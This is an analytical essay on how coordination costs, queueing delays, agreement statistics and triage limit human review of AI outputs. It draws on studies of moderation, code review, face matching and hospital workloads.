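# Coordination costs and the limits of human review of AI outputs

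## What review teams do and how their performance is measured

Human review of AI outputs means having people check what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect. Companies use it to train chatbots, enforce their rules of use, test new models and approve software that AI has written. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded institutions, Naito (2026) points out that such rules presuppose reviewers with enough time to check carefully what they approve, however much output arrives.

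A review team is a group of people who judge outputs one by one. Annotators rate or label a model's answers, and developers use the labels to train or evaluate the model. For instance, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions human trainers who review the responses of the company's chatbot, Claude, during training. Moderators decide whether a conversation, a post or an account breaks a company's rules. A red team attacks a model on purpose, and red-team graders work alongside it to judge whether an attack drew out something harmful. Code reviewers read a proposed change to a program, known as a pull request, and approve it or send it back.

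### The path of one output

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of the review process for a ChatGPT conversation in which a user seems to be planning violence. Software first scans activity and flags possible violations, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known illegal material. Users can also report content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which says only that staff "may" review what is flagged. A flag therefore doesn't guarantee human review, and a conversation that neither software nor a user flags never reaches a moderator through this process.

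At OpenAI, the first reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation, or escalate a hard case to a more expert reviewer. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If the danger to others looks imminent and credible, the company notifies the police. If a violation warrants a ban, the company tries to cut off access at once, and the user can appeal.

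Many review teams add a second reader, who judges the same item independently, or an audit, in which someone re-checks a sample of finished work. Code is also often reviewed again after it changes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who supervise AI coding agents. Some said they had to review the code again after every fix because the agent might have changed something elsewhere, so a single pull request can require several reviews.

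It matters where along this route a case goes wrong. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack but failed to warn the police. If the allegations are true, selection worked and escalation failed, so extra first readers would not have helped.

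Appeals provide some of the few public figures on review performance. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the later period, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. This ratio covers only appealed bans, so it isn't the error rate for all bans. Some wrongly banned users never appeal, and appeals don't reveal accounts that should have been banned but weren't.

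### Catch rates, false alarms and seeded items

The two simplest measures are throughput, the number of items a team finishes per unit of time, and coverage, the share of all outputs that a person reviews at the intended depth. Neither indicates whether the verdicts are right.

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, a team needs both the catch rate, which is the share of bad items the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good items the reviewer flags. Either rate is misleading on its own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study that used language models as reviewers, illustrates its measures with a catch rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 58%. Suppose 10 items in every 1,000 are bad. A reviewer with those rates would flag about 584 items, and someone would then have to sort through them to find the 10 bad ones. The study also records whether a rejection names the rule the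 item broke, because a reviewer who suspects everything will catch some errors by accident.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on 12 pairs of photographs each. Nine pairs showed different people whom commercial face-recognition software would wrongly match at one or more security settings, and the other three showed the same person twice. The volunteers caught about 91% of the false matches from the loosest range of settings and 79% of those from the strictest. They accepted only 67% of the true matches, a false alarm rate of about 33% if "not sure" counts as a rejection. The researchers deliberately picked hard pairs, and they warn that the nine-to-three mix may have made people more likely to answer "different".

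A stricter setting leaves fewer errors, but the ones that remain are the closest lookalikes, which explains the drop from 91% to 79%. Better software can therefore lower a team's catch rate even if the reviewers are as good as before. After a change of model, this year's catch rate isn't directly comparable with last year's, because the reviewers are checking for a different set of errors.

Edakoth and colleagues could score their volunteers because they knew who was in the photographs. In live work, reviewers have no known answers to be scored against. Let V be the number of outputs, p the share that contain an error and d the share of errors that reviewers detect. The institution then sees V × p × d errors, as Naito notes, while V × p × (1 − d) go undetected. If 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors, an attentive team might report 90 and a tired one 30, so the tired team would appear to be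 checking a more accurate model.

Managers usually get around this problem by adding seeded items, which have known answers, to the queue to measure the reviewers. If a reviewer flags 40 of 50 seeded bad items, the estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points with so few seeds. Seeded good items give the false alarm rate in the same way. However, seeds take time away from real items, reviewers may recognise them and try harder on them, and managers can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of. Naito proposes combining periodic audits that use seeded errors with records of how error rates change with daily workload, so that an institution can keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise.

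### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require an answer key. Two people judge the same items, and someone counts how often their verdicts match. But a high match rate doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since two moderators who approve everything agree perfectly while missing every violation.

Part of the trouble is luck. Jacob Cohen, the statistician behind the standard correction, pointed out, as McHugh recounts, that people who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

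κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 items, each flags 10, and their verdicts match on 90. Only one set of counts fits:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If each reviewer had flagged a tenth of the items at random, both would flag an item with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Although the reviewers agreed on 90% of the items, they both flagged only 5 of the 15 that either flagged.

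Even the corrected figure, kappa, does not measure accuracy. It would be 0.44 if all ten of A's flags were right and only five of B's were. It would also be 0.44 if all 15 flagged items were bad, in which case each reviewer missed at least a third of the bad items, or if all the bad items were among the 85 that both reviewers passed.

Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. Had each reviewer flagged 50 items and still matched the other on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Two researchers screening medical studies for *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management* agreed on 82% of titles and abstracts, with a kappa of 0.50, and then on 80% of full texts, with a kappa of 0.56. Kappa rose even though agreement fell slightly, because chance agreement was lower in the second round (about 0.55 against 0.64, working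 back from the formula). Two other pairs on the same project agreed to exclude every article in their small batches, which left kappa undefined because the formula then divides zero by zero. When bad outputs are rare, reviewers can agree often and still have a low kappa, so comparisons of kappa between annotation projects need to take into account how common bad outputs were in each.

### Volume, time and capacity

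All of these measures assume that someone has time to read. Naito writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Imagine 20 reviewers who each read for six hours a day. Together they have 7,200 minutes, and at five minutes per item they can finish 1,440 items. If 2,000 arrive, the work needs 10,000 minutes and something has to give.

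When more items arrive than reviewers can handle, the team loses coverage, depth or speed. It can leave 560 items unread each day, cut each review to 3.6 minutes to finish them all, or leave the extra 560 for the next day. With the last option, the backlog after ten working days would amount to nearly four days' work. Queueing theory explains why waiting times start to grow well before load reaches capacity. A similar overload seems to have occurred at OpenAI, where Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

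Shallower review is the hardest of these to notice because the items still count as reviewed. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The load per reviewer roughly doubled, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet reversals of approved changes stayed flat, as did later fixes. Automated review had spread in the meantime and may have caught what human reviewers missed, or there may be damage that those two measures don't capture.

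L can change. It includes working out what kind of claim an output makes, judging it, and acting on the judgment. Naito argues that more accurate models may shorten the judging, but that a rejection still needs written reasons and an accepted finding still needs a response. Growth in the total load matters more in the long run. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay fixed, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Reviewers keep up indefinitely only if their capacity grows as fast as the load.

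Naito fairly calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L depends on a "required depth" that somebody has to choose, and C depends on how long people can read attentively. The growth argument also applies best where anyone may submit as much as they like. A hospital whose doctors check AI diagnoses controls its caseload and may well keep pace.

### Coordination cost and the four limits

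Available reviewer time is always less than paid time. Coordination cost is the working time and accuracy that a team loses because it must divide judgments among people and keep them consistent. It includes training, rule updates, handovers, escalation and audits. Suppose the 20 reviewers above work eight-hour days and each spend two hours a day on coordination, which leaves the team 120 hours a day for reading. The company then hires ten more, and coordinating 30 people takes three hours of each person's day. The team now reads for 150 hours a day, so 50% more reviewers have added only 25% more reading time. These figures are invented, and how fast the overhead really grows with team size is an empirical question. Capacity also depends on reads per item, the number of people who independently judge the same item. Requiring two reads of every item instead of one halves the number of items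 a team can finish.

A review organisation may be unable to keep up because of any of four limits, which need different remedies. The most obvious is the number of qualified people. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, a study of scientific peer review with 45 expert scientists, the volume of research is growing faster than the pool of people able to judge it. Hiring and training help if suitable people exist.

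Time lost to coordination is a different problem, and hiring can make it worse. A team may have plenty of able reviewers who spend hours in briefings on the latest rules.

If two moderators would decide the same case differently, the outcome for the user depends on who reviews it, and a third person may have to settle the disagreement. Stricter rules and more training can make decisions more consistent, but both require more coordination.

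Shared error, the tendency of reviewers to be wrong on the same items, is easy to mistake for success because the reviewers agree. In the face-recognition study, volunteers missed 21% of false matches at the strictest setting. If a random fifth of reviewers miss each pair, two independent readers both miss about 4% of them. When everyone misses the same fifth of the pairs, the second reader adds nothing. The chance that two reviewers both miss a bad item is m² + r × m × (1 − m), where m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between their errors. This comes to about 13% when m is 0.21 and r is 0.5. Edakoth and colleagues found that misses varied nearly twofold depending on which company's algorithm supplied the pairs, so some items are harder for everyone.

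Adding AI reviewers may not solve this. In the peer-review study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. Reviewers who notice the same things will probably also miss many of the same things, although overlap in the points raised is not a direct measure of shared mistakes.

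## What queueing theory says about review backlogs

A team with enough reviewer hours for its average workload can still keep people waiting, because items arrive unevenly and some take much longer to judge than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates those waits to utilisation (ρ), the share of reviewer time that arriving work takes up. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example can finish 1,440 items a day, so if they receive 1,300, their utilisation is about 90%.

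### Why waits grow before a team is full

Reviewers can't save idle time for later, so an empty hour in the morning doesn't help when a dozen items arrive at noon. They can work off a backlog only in the time that new arrivals leave free, which is 1 − ρ of the day, where ρ is utilisation. At 80% utilisation, an hour's worth of backlog takes about five hours to clear. At 95% it takes about 20, and another burst will probably come before then.

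For a single reviewer, the average wait grows in proportion to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the reviewer's utilisation. This factor is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The same increase in volume lengthens the wait far more when the reviewer is already busy. If arrivals rise by 4%, a reviewer at 80% utilisation moves to 83.2% and the factor rises from 4 to about 5, while a reviewer at 95% moves to 98.8% and the factor rises from 19 to about 82.

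The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait in full:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

W is the average time an item waits before someone starts on it, and S is the average handling time. The middle term depends on how much handling times vary, measured by c², their variance divided by S². If every item takes the same time, c² is 0 and the middle term is one half. If handling times follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption under which short jobs are common and very long ones rare, c² and the middle term are both 1, so the term has no effect on W.

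Suppose items take five minutes on average and utilisation is 80%. If every item takes exactly five minutes, the average wait is 4 × 0.5 × 5, or 10 minutes. If nine items in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, the average is still five minutes, but c² is 3.24 and the wait rises to 42 minutes. A manager who tracked only average handling time would see no difference between the two workloads.

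The formula assumes a single reviewer and arrivals that are random but not clustered. Real work often comes in bursts, such as around deadlines or product launches. Kingman's approximation accounts for this by replacing the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. Both formulas describe long-run averages. If a reviewer reaches 99% utilisation for one afternoon, items won't wait 99 handling times, because a queue takes a long time to build up to that level.

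Once ρ reaches 1, waits keep growing and have no long-run average. Naito points out that capping each reviewer's load doesn't solve this. The cap keeps reviews careful, but if more work enters the queue than reviewers are allowed to take on, the backlog grows without limit. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by throughput, so waits grow with the backlog. To keep waits bounded, an institution also has to control what enters the queue. Naito suggests adjusting the cost of extra submissions, as a congestion charge does for traffic.

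### Large teams and shared queues

The outlook is better for a large team whose members all draw on the same queue. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, compare this with giving each server a separate queue. A shared queue prevents one reviewer from sitting idle while a colleague has five items waiting, which may happen with separate queues.

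Sharing a queue greatly reduces waiting, even when reviewers stay equally busy. If items arrive at random, handling times are exponentially distributed and each reviewer is busy 95% of the time, an item for a lone reviewer waits 19 handling times on average. The average wait falls to about 1.65 handling times when ten reviewers share a queue, and to about 0.10 when a hundred do. If an item takes five minutes to handle on average, those waits are 95 minutes, about 8 minutes, and about 30 seconds, respectively.

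Larger teams can also run closer to full capacity. Let a be the workload expressed as the number of reviewers it would keep busy on average. The square-root staffing rule sets the number of reviewers, N, at

N = a + β√a

where a higher β means more spare staff and shorter waits. The square root appears because independent random arrivals partly cancel out. The number of items in progress typically fluctuates by about √a around its average, so the cushion needs to grow only with √a. For β = 1, the rule gives:

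| Workload (a) | Reviewers (N) | Spare reviewers | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 5 | 83% |
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 91% |
| 400 | 420 | 20 | 95% |

In each row, about a quarter of items have to wait. A manager who gave the largest team the same 20% margin as the smallest would pay for 80 spare reviewers when 20 would be enough. With only five spare reviewers for a workload of 400, most items would wait.

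The staffing in the last row is adequate only if arrivals are independent, so that random fluctuations cancel out. A news event or a new model can raise the whole workload at once. If the workload is 10% above forecast, the team of 30 has work for 27.5 people and can keep up, but the team of 420 has work for 440 and falls further behind every day. A large team that has used its scale to cut spare capacity is therefore more exposed to forecasting errors.

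The advantage of size also depends on reviewers being able to take one another's items. If a hundred reviewers are split into ten language teams of ten, each still at 95% utilisation, the mean wait rises about sixteenfold, from 0.10 to 1.65 handling times, with the same people doing the same amount of work. Getting the wait back down to 0.10 would take 13 reviewers per language, or 130 in all.

Dividing the work by policy area or expertise has the same effect, and each further division multiplies the number of queues. If each of the ten language teams split again into five policy areas, there would be 50 queues with two reviewers each, and the mean wait would be about 9 handling times. Training reviewers to cover several areas would recover some of the loss, but training takes time away from review. It is therefore hard to separate a shortage of reviewers from a coordination problem, because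 a company that appears to need more reviewers may instead need reviewers who can do more kinds of work.

### Facebook's simulator

Facebook's review system broke many of the assumptions behind these formulas, so the company built a simulator. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah et al., 2021) describes thousands of reviewers whose jobs take from a few seconds to many minutes. Arrival and review rates change over time, and capacity doesn't always match demand. Standard results on which job to take first also assume that the harm from delay is known and rises smoothly. At Facebook, the harm depends on how many people view a post while it waits and on how serious the violation is, which is unknown until someone reviews the post. Ordinary experiments are difficult too, because reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others.

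QUEST replays historical work. Its inputs are the jobs that entered the system, with their handling times, final labels and view counts over time, and the reviewers' schedules and skills. Each queue holds similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one market, in order of priority. When a simulated reviewer becomes free, they take the highest-priority job they have the skills for. Jobs can move between queues or pause and reopen, as they do in the live system. To test a busier period or a smaller workforce, the researchers resample the records to change the volume while keeping the mix of jobs roughly the same.

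One test examined a plan to move work between sites. Reviewers in Texas handled queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handled queues B and C. Under the plan, Texas would take over queue B for a reason such as time zones. Available reviewer time stayed at 1,660 hours, but the work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from a job's entry into the queue to its final decision (turnaround) rose from 189 seconds to 1,343.

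So 3% more work led to turnaround about seven times as long. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) would rise about ninefold between those two levels, so the simple formula gets the scale of the problem roughly right even where its assumptions fail. A plan can look feasible when someone adds up the hours and still lead to long delays.

The hours in this example come from historical data, and the turnaround times come from the simulation. Makhijani and colleagues warn that their plots use simulated data and that they disguised the numbers on the vertical axes to protect company information, so the plots show only the direction of an effect. They don't say whether they also altered the turnaround times. The example is better evidence of how steeply delays can rise than of how fast Facebook reviewed posts in 2021.

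Better priorities can reduce the harm from a backlog, although they don't add reviewer time. In another simulation, the best order of work depended on the number of reviewers. There were 51 queues in three groups, with most of the valuable reviews in groups A and C. When capacity was short, reviewers prevented more harm for their effort by strictly prioritizing A, then B, then C, because they spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, it was better to draw 60% of jobs from A and C together and 40% from B.

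### AI drafts, human review and rework

When errors that pass review come back later as repairs, the amount of work per item depends on how well people review it. The analysis so far has left this out. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) adds this rework to the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to examine tasks that AI drafts and people check.

In their model a draft costs almost no human time to produce. A reviewer then spends time t checking it. With probability e an error escapes, and the team later spends w hours on average putting it right. The average human time per draft is

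t + e × w

Longer review lowers e, but with diminishing returns:

e = e_min + (e₀ − e_min) × exp(−a × t)

Here e₀ is the chance that an error escapes without review, e_min is the chance that it escapes however long the reviewer looks, and a now stands for the reviewer's skill at finding errors.

Most drafts need only the review, while a few need the review and a long repair. The average can therefore fall while the spread of handling times grows, and the queue depends on both. Let S be average human time per task, as before. AI assistance shortens the average wait only if

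(1 + c²_AI)/(1 + c²_manual) < (S_manual/S_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI)/(1 − ρ_manual)

The left side measures how much less predictable the work has become, and the right side combines the time saved per task with the extra slack this creates. If the left side is larger, queues lengthen even though tasks get faster on average.

Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with a task that takes an hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, each review takes half an hour and 15% of drafts lead to rework. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25. At a workload that would keep the manual team busy 50% of the time, the average wait is 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted team. At 90%, the manual wait is nearly five hours and the AI-assisted wait is just over three. The waits are equal when manual utilisation is about 76%. Below that level, the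 team has enough slack that the occasional long repair matters more than the time saved.

With these numbers, the longer wait has little effect on total time because AI also shortens the task itself. At 50% manual utilisation, waiting and handling together take about 93 minutes with or without AI. A customer would notice little difference, but a manager might have expected the 15% reduction in handling time to make the service 15% faster.

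AI can also help a team that has more work than it can handle, but only if review and expected rework take less human time than doing the task by hand. Suppose manual work would fill 110% of the team's capacity. With the savings in the example, at least 61% of tasks would have to go through AI before the backlog stopped growing. At 120%, the team would be overloaded even if every task went through AI. The calculation also has to include repairs by customers or other departments, because leaving them out overstates the time AI saves.

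Congestion changes how carefully people should review, too. An extra minute on one draft delays everything behind it, so reviewer time becomes more expensive as the queue grows. In the model, a reviewer first glances at a draft and estimates the chance that it contains an error. The draft is worth checking only if that chance exceeds

cost of an hour of reviewer time / (reviewer skill × loss from an escaped error)

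The reviewer skips drafts whose risk is below this threshold and checks the others until their remaining risk falls to it. When the queue grows, the threshold rises, so more drafts pass unread and the rest get shorter reviews.

This is most troubling when drafts become riskier. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the arrival rate stays the same but high-risk drafts become more common. Reviewers have more to check, so utilisation rises from 50% to 62%, and the threshold for review rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error, which would have been reviewed before the change, now passes unread even though the team has ample spare capacity.

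Such a reviewer is following a policy that minimises the combined harm from errors and delay, and is neither tired nor careless. A manager who wants deeper review therefore has to make delay less harmful, add capacity or forbid reviewers from trading depth for speed. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without comment increased as the review load grew. The model could explain this, but so could fatigue or reasonable trust in automated checks.

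Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit the model to workplace data. The spread of handling times under AI would be the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on rare failures that may take months to appear. The model also represents the whole team as one server, so a long repair holds up every task behind it. In a team of a hundred with a shared queue, the same repair would occupy one person while the other 99 kept working. The model therefore probably exaggerates the delay for large, flexible teams. It fits better where all difficult cases go to a few senior people, which is the interpretation Bartolucci and Vivo suggest.

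### Reviewers change pace under load

One objection to all these calculations is that people don't work at a fixed speed. Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on this because they record when each patient arrives, receives care and leaves.

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, examined about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and more than 17,000 patient transports at a large US teaching hospital. When load in the surgical unit rose by 10%, patients' stays fell by about two days. Staff may have just sent people home early, so the researchers also studied porters, who move patients around the hospital and can't leave a trip unfinished. When their load rose by 20%, porters took half a minute off trips that averaged 13 minutes.

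Even a small change in reviewing speed matters when a team is close to capacity. Suppose a review team is at 90% utilisation and arrivals rise by 10%. With fixed handling times, utilisation reaches 99%. If reviewers also become 5% faster, it reaches only about 94%, and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 16 instead of 99. The basic formula assumes fixed handling times, so it can overstate the effect of a short rush.

Over longer periods it can be too optimistic. Kc and Terwiesch found that a week at 1% above the average load lengthened surgical stays by about six hours. A 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood of death, and early discharge was associated with a small increase in mortality. In the review example, if tired reviewers worked 5% slower than normal instead of 5% faster, utilisation would be about 104% and the backlog would grow.

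Other hospital studies found that crowding can slow work down before staff speed it up. Batt and Terwiesch's *Doctors Under Load* (2012) found that when an emergency department was crowded, common steps such as collecting laboratory samples took longer, while staff changed their clinical behaviour to speed up treatment. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, which used two years of data from 203 California hospitals, found that patients stayed longer as occupancy rose, until it reached a tipping point after which hospitals discharged them early. A single speed-up percentage is therefore a poor basis for planning a review team.

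Reviewers can also speed up by reading less, and nothing shows that a review is complete in the way that reaching the destination shows that a porter's trip is complete.

Human behaviour can also undo the benefits of a shared queue. In *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, Song, Tucker and Murrell (2015) studied an emergency department in northern California that switched from shared to separate queues in August 2008. After the switch, patients joined a particular doctor's queue on arrival, rather than being assigned a doctor only when a bed became free. They found that the average stay fell by 17% and the average wait by 9% relative to a control group, although simple queueing models predict longer waits after such a change. For a patient of medium severity, that meant 39 minutes less in the department and four minutes less waiting.

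The researchers attribute the improvement to ownership. Doctors could see who was waiting for them and controlled their own beds, so they had a reason to chase test results and discharge patients promptly. With a shared queue, a doctor who slowed down near the end of a shift could leave the next patient to a colleague. The data cover 231,081 patients, but they come from one hospital with two to five doctors on duty. The estimated effect also depends on the analysis. Song and colleagues had put the reduction in length of stay at 10% in their 2013 working paper.

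How far this applies to AI review depends on the job. An emergency doctor looks after several patients at once and can do a lot to speed up each case. A code reviewer who has to chase an author for changes is in a similar position, so making a named person responsible for each review may well help. The case for a shared queue is stronger for a moderator who judges a five-minute item and moves on, because the moderator has much less to manage. Even then, it can make sense to separate quick ratings from long investigations so that the quick ones don't wait behind the slow ones.

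### Choosing items when capacity varies

Most companies can't send every output to a person, so they use triage, sorting outputs by risk and sending only some to reviewers. Often, software scores each output and sends anything above a fixed cutoff to a person. This works badly when staffing changes. If nine reviewers work during the day and two at night, a cutoff that suits the day shift will overload the night shift, and one that suits the night shift will leave day reviewers idle.

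The cutoff works better if it depends on the queue. An item should go to a person only if the expected harm from relying on the software outweighs the cost of the review plus the delay it causes to other items. Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that, under their assumptions, the best cutoff rises as the backlog grows. The team accepts a little more risk on borderline items to keep serious ones from waiting too long.

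Their model also allows the software to become less reliable over time, for instance because users' requests change. Items with the same risk score then contain more errors, so for any given backlog the cutoff should fall and more items should go to people. The queue acts as a buffer while engineers repair the software, but as it fills, the cutoff rises again. If volume and unreliability are high enough together, no cutoff can both maintain the safety standard and stop the queue from growing without limit. The company then has to add capacity, reduce volume or accept a lower standard.

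Triage mistakes can also delay items that the software scored correctly. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) analyses this delay and proposes choosing the classifier by how well the queue performs with it. Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can differ on this measure if one makes its mistakes on items that take a long time to review.

Selection also affects what the software can learn, because reviewers' verdicts often serve as training data and reviewers see only what the software sends them. If the software wrongly rates a whole category as harmless, nobody reviews that category and the error isn't corrected. A company therefore needs to reserve some reviewer time for items whose risk is uncertain, even when the queue is long and other items look more urgent.

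## Theories of dividing review work and combining judgments

Queueing formulas take reviewers' available hours as given, but coordination reduces those hours, and the loss may grow with team size. A company with extra reviewers can also assign several people to each item, which helps only if they make different mistakes.

### Communication pairs and hierarchies

Frederick Brooks, who ran the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why large teams can be slow. If everyone has to work with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people who must coordinate. A team of 20 has 190 pairs, and a team of 30 has 435.

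The 20 reviewers in the earlier example each spend two hours of an eight-hour day on coordination, or a little over six minutes per colleague. If that rate holds as the team grows, its total reading time rises from 120 hours a day with 20 people to a peak of 156 hours with 38 or 39. Beyond that point, each new reviewer takes more reading time from colleagues than they add, and with 77 people coordination fills the whole day.

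Brooks applied the pairwise count only to work whose parts affect one another. Cotton pickers don't need to talk, so twice as many of them finish in half the time. Rating chatbot answers is closer to picking cotton than to building an operating system, because a reviewer can judge one item without knowing what a colleague decided about another. Reviewers only have to share an understanding of the rules, so pairwise growth is a worst case for most review teams. Code reviewers are more like Brooks's programmers, because a change to one part of a program can break another.

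New people also need training, which takes time from experienced staff. In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers have four months for a project but spend two months on the first month's work. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. At the end of that month, the team has five trained people, one month left and more than seven person-months of work to do. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A review manager who hires during a backlog also loses time to training at first, but the new reviewers can then take items from the queue without the work having to be divided again, as it was in Brooks's example.

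In a hierarchy, most pairs of reviewers don't need to coordinate. Suppose a company divides 100 reviewers into ten teams of ten, each with a lead who represents it. If people coordinate with everyone on their own team, and the leads also coordinate with one another, there are 495 pairs instead of 4,950. If people talk only to their direct superior, there are 99 links. Brooks warned that such a tree is "a barely passable approximation" to how people really communicate, which is why organisations also set up committees and task forces.

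Written rulings can replace many conversations. Brooks recommended that a system's designers log every question they received and its answer, and circulate the log each week. A policy team can do the same for moderators who ask how to apply a rule. But everyone then has to read the rulings. Within six months, the OS/360 project's shared manual was about five feet thick, and some 150 pages changed every day. Keeping it up to date took a significant part of the working day.

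Some recent evidence on how coordination grows comes from AI agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) measured the share of working time that teams of agents spent on actions directed at one another or at their shared organisation. The share rose from 12% with one specialist agent to 30% with eight. A tree model fitted this growth well, unlike a model in which every agent coordinates with every other. Both teams that barely coordinated and teams that coordinated heavily did worse than average, and the best share of time to spend coordinating was higher for large teams. The percentages may not apply to human teams, because people need meetings and training that software agents don't. But the result suggests that even workers who are free to contact anyone may not coordinate with everyone.

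### Specialists and escalation

Dividing work by subject lets each person learn more about a narrower area. Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits how far this can go. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is often the tighter limit. In their model, each of n team members handles 1/n of the tasks, and net output per person is

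B(H, n) − C(n)

Here B is output per person before coordination costs, H is the general knowledge people bring to the work, and C is the coordination cost per person. Both B and C rise with n. The team is at its best size when one more specialist would add as much to C as to B.

Becker and Murphy's example of pediatricians fits review work well. Most pediatricians don't specialise in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several specialists. Similarly, nobody knows which rule an output breaks until someone has read it. If separate teams handle fraud and threats, a message that involves both may have to go through two queues. Splitting the reviewers also loses some of the benefit of a shared queue.

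Specialisation is more useful when there is more to know. Pediatricians, for example, specialise in liver disease and cancer, which require extensive knowledge to detect and treat. By the same reasoning, a company has a stronger case for using specialists to check AI answers about chemistry than to check for spam. The model can't give the best size for an actual team until someone measures how B and C change.

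Luis Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, shows how an organisation can use experts without sending them every case. Routine cases stay with front-line workers, who pass on only the ones they can't solve. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a two-layer version. A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of problems and asks an expert about the rest. Each request takes a time h, measured as a fraction of the time the worker spends on a problem, even if the expert turns out not to know the answer. One expert can therefore support

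n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Suppose an expert spends half as long on an escalated case as a reviewer spends on an ordinary one, so h is 0.5. If reviewers settle 90% of cases themselves, one expert can support 20 of them. If better training raises that share to 95%, the expert can support 40. The formula keeps the expert busy all the time, which would lead to endless queues if cases arrived at random. With the expert at 80% utilisation, the 20 reviewers become 16.

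A more serious problem is that workers in this model always know when they have failed. A moderator who mistakes a coded threat for a joke closes the case, so the expert never sees it. The expert's workload can then look manageable because reviewers are overlooking the hard cases. Audits of closed cases can reveal this, but they use some of the expert time the hierarchy was meant to save.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. In their model, computing power is plentiful, so human time remains the bottleneck. If the AI knows about as much as a front-line worker, it takes over routine work and pushes some people into problem solving, while the most knowledgeable people support the AI. If it knows as much as an expert, it answers questions from the least knowledgeable workers, and some former experts return to routine work. In a December 2024 draft, they add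 that the less capable AI makes firms smaller, less productive and less decentralised, while the more capable AI makes them larger, more productive and more decentralised.

The formula for an expert's span also applies to AI workers. With h at 0.5, an expert could support 20 agents that solve 90% of their problems, or 200 that solve 99%. This could relieve the review shortage, but only if the AI flags the problems it can't solve. If its wrong answers look like its right ones, people have to check every answer, and their workload depends on total output instead of the number of exceptions.

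In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm uses AI as both worker and expert, because the AI expert could solve exactly the same problems as the AI worker. This assumption is extreme, since a real system may catch some of its own mistakes on a second attempt. *The Turing Valley* (2024) relaxes a related assumption by letting people and machines each know things the other doesn't. An AI reviewer that is weaker than a person overall can then still be useful if it handles cases the person can't.

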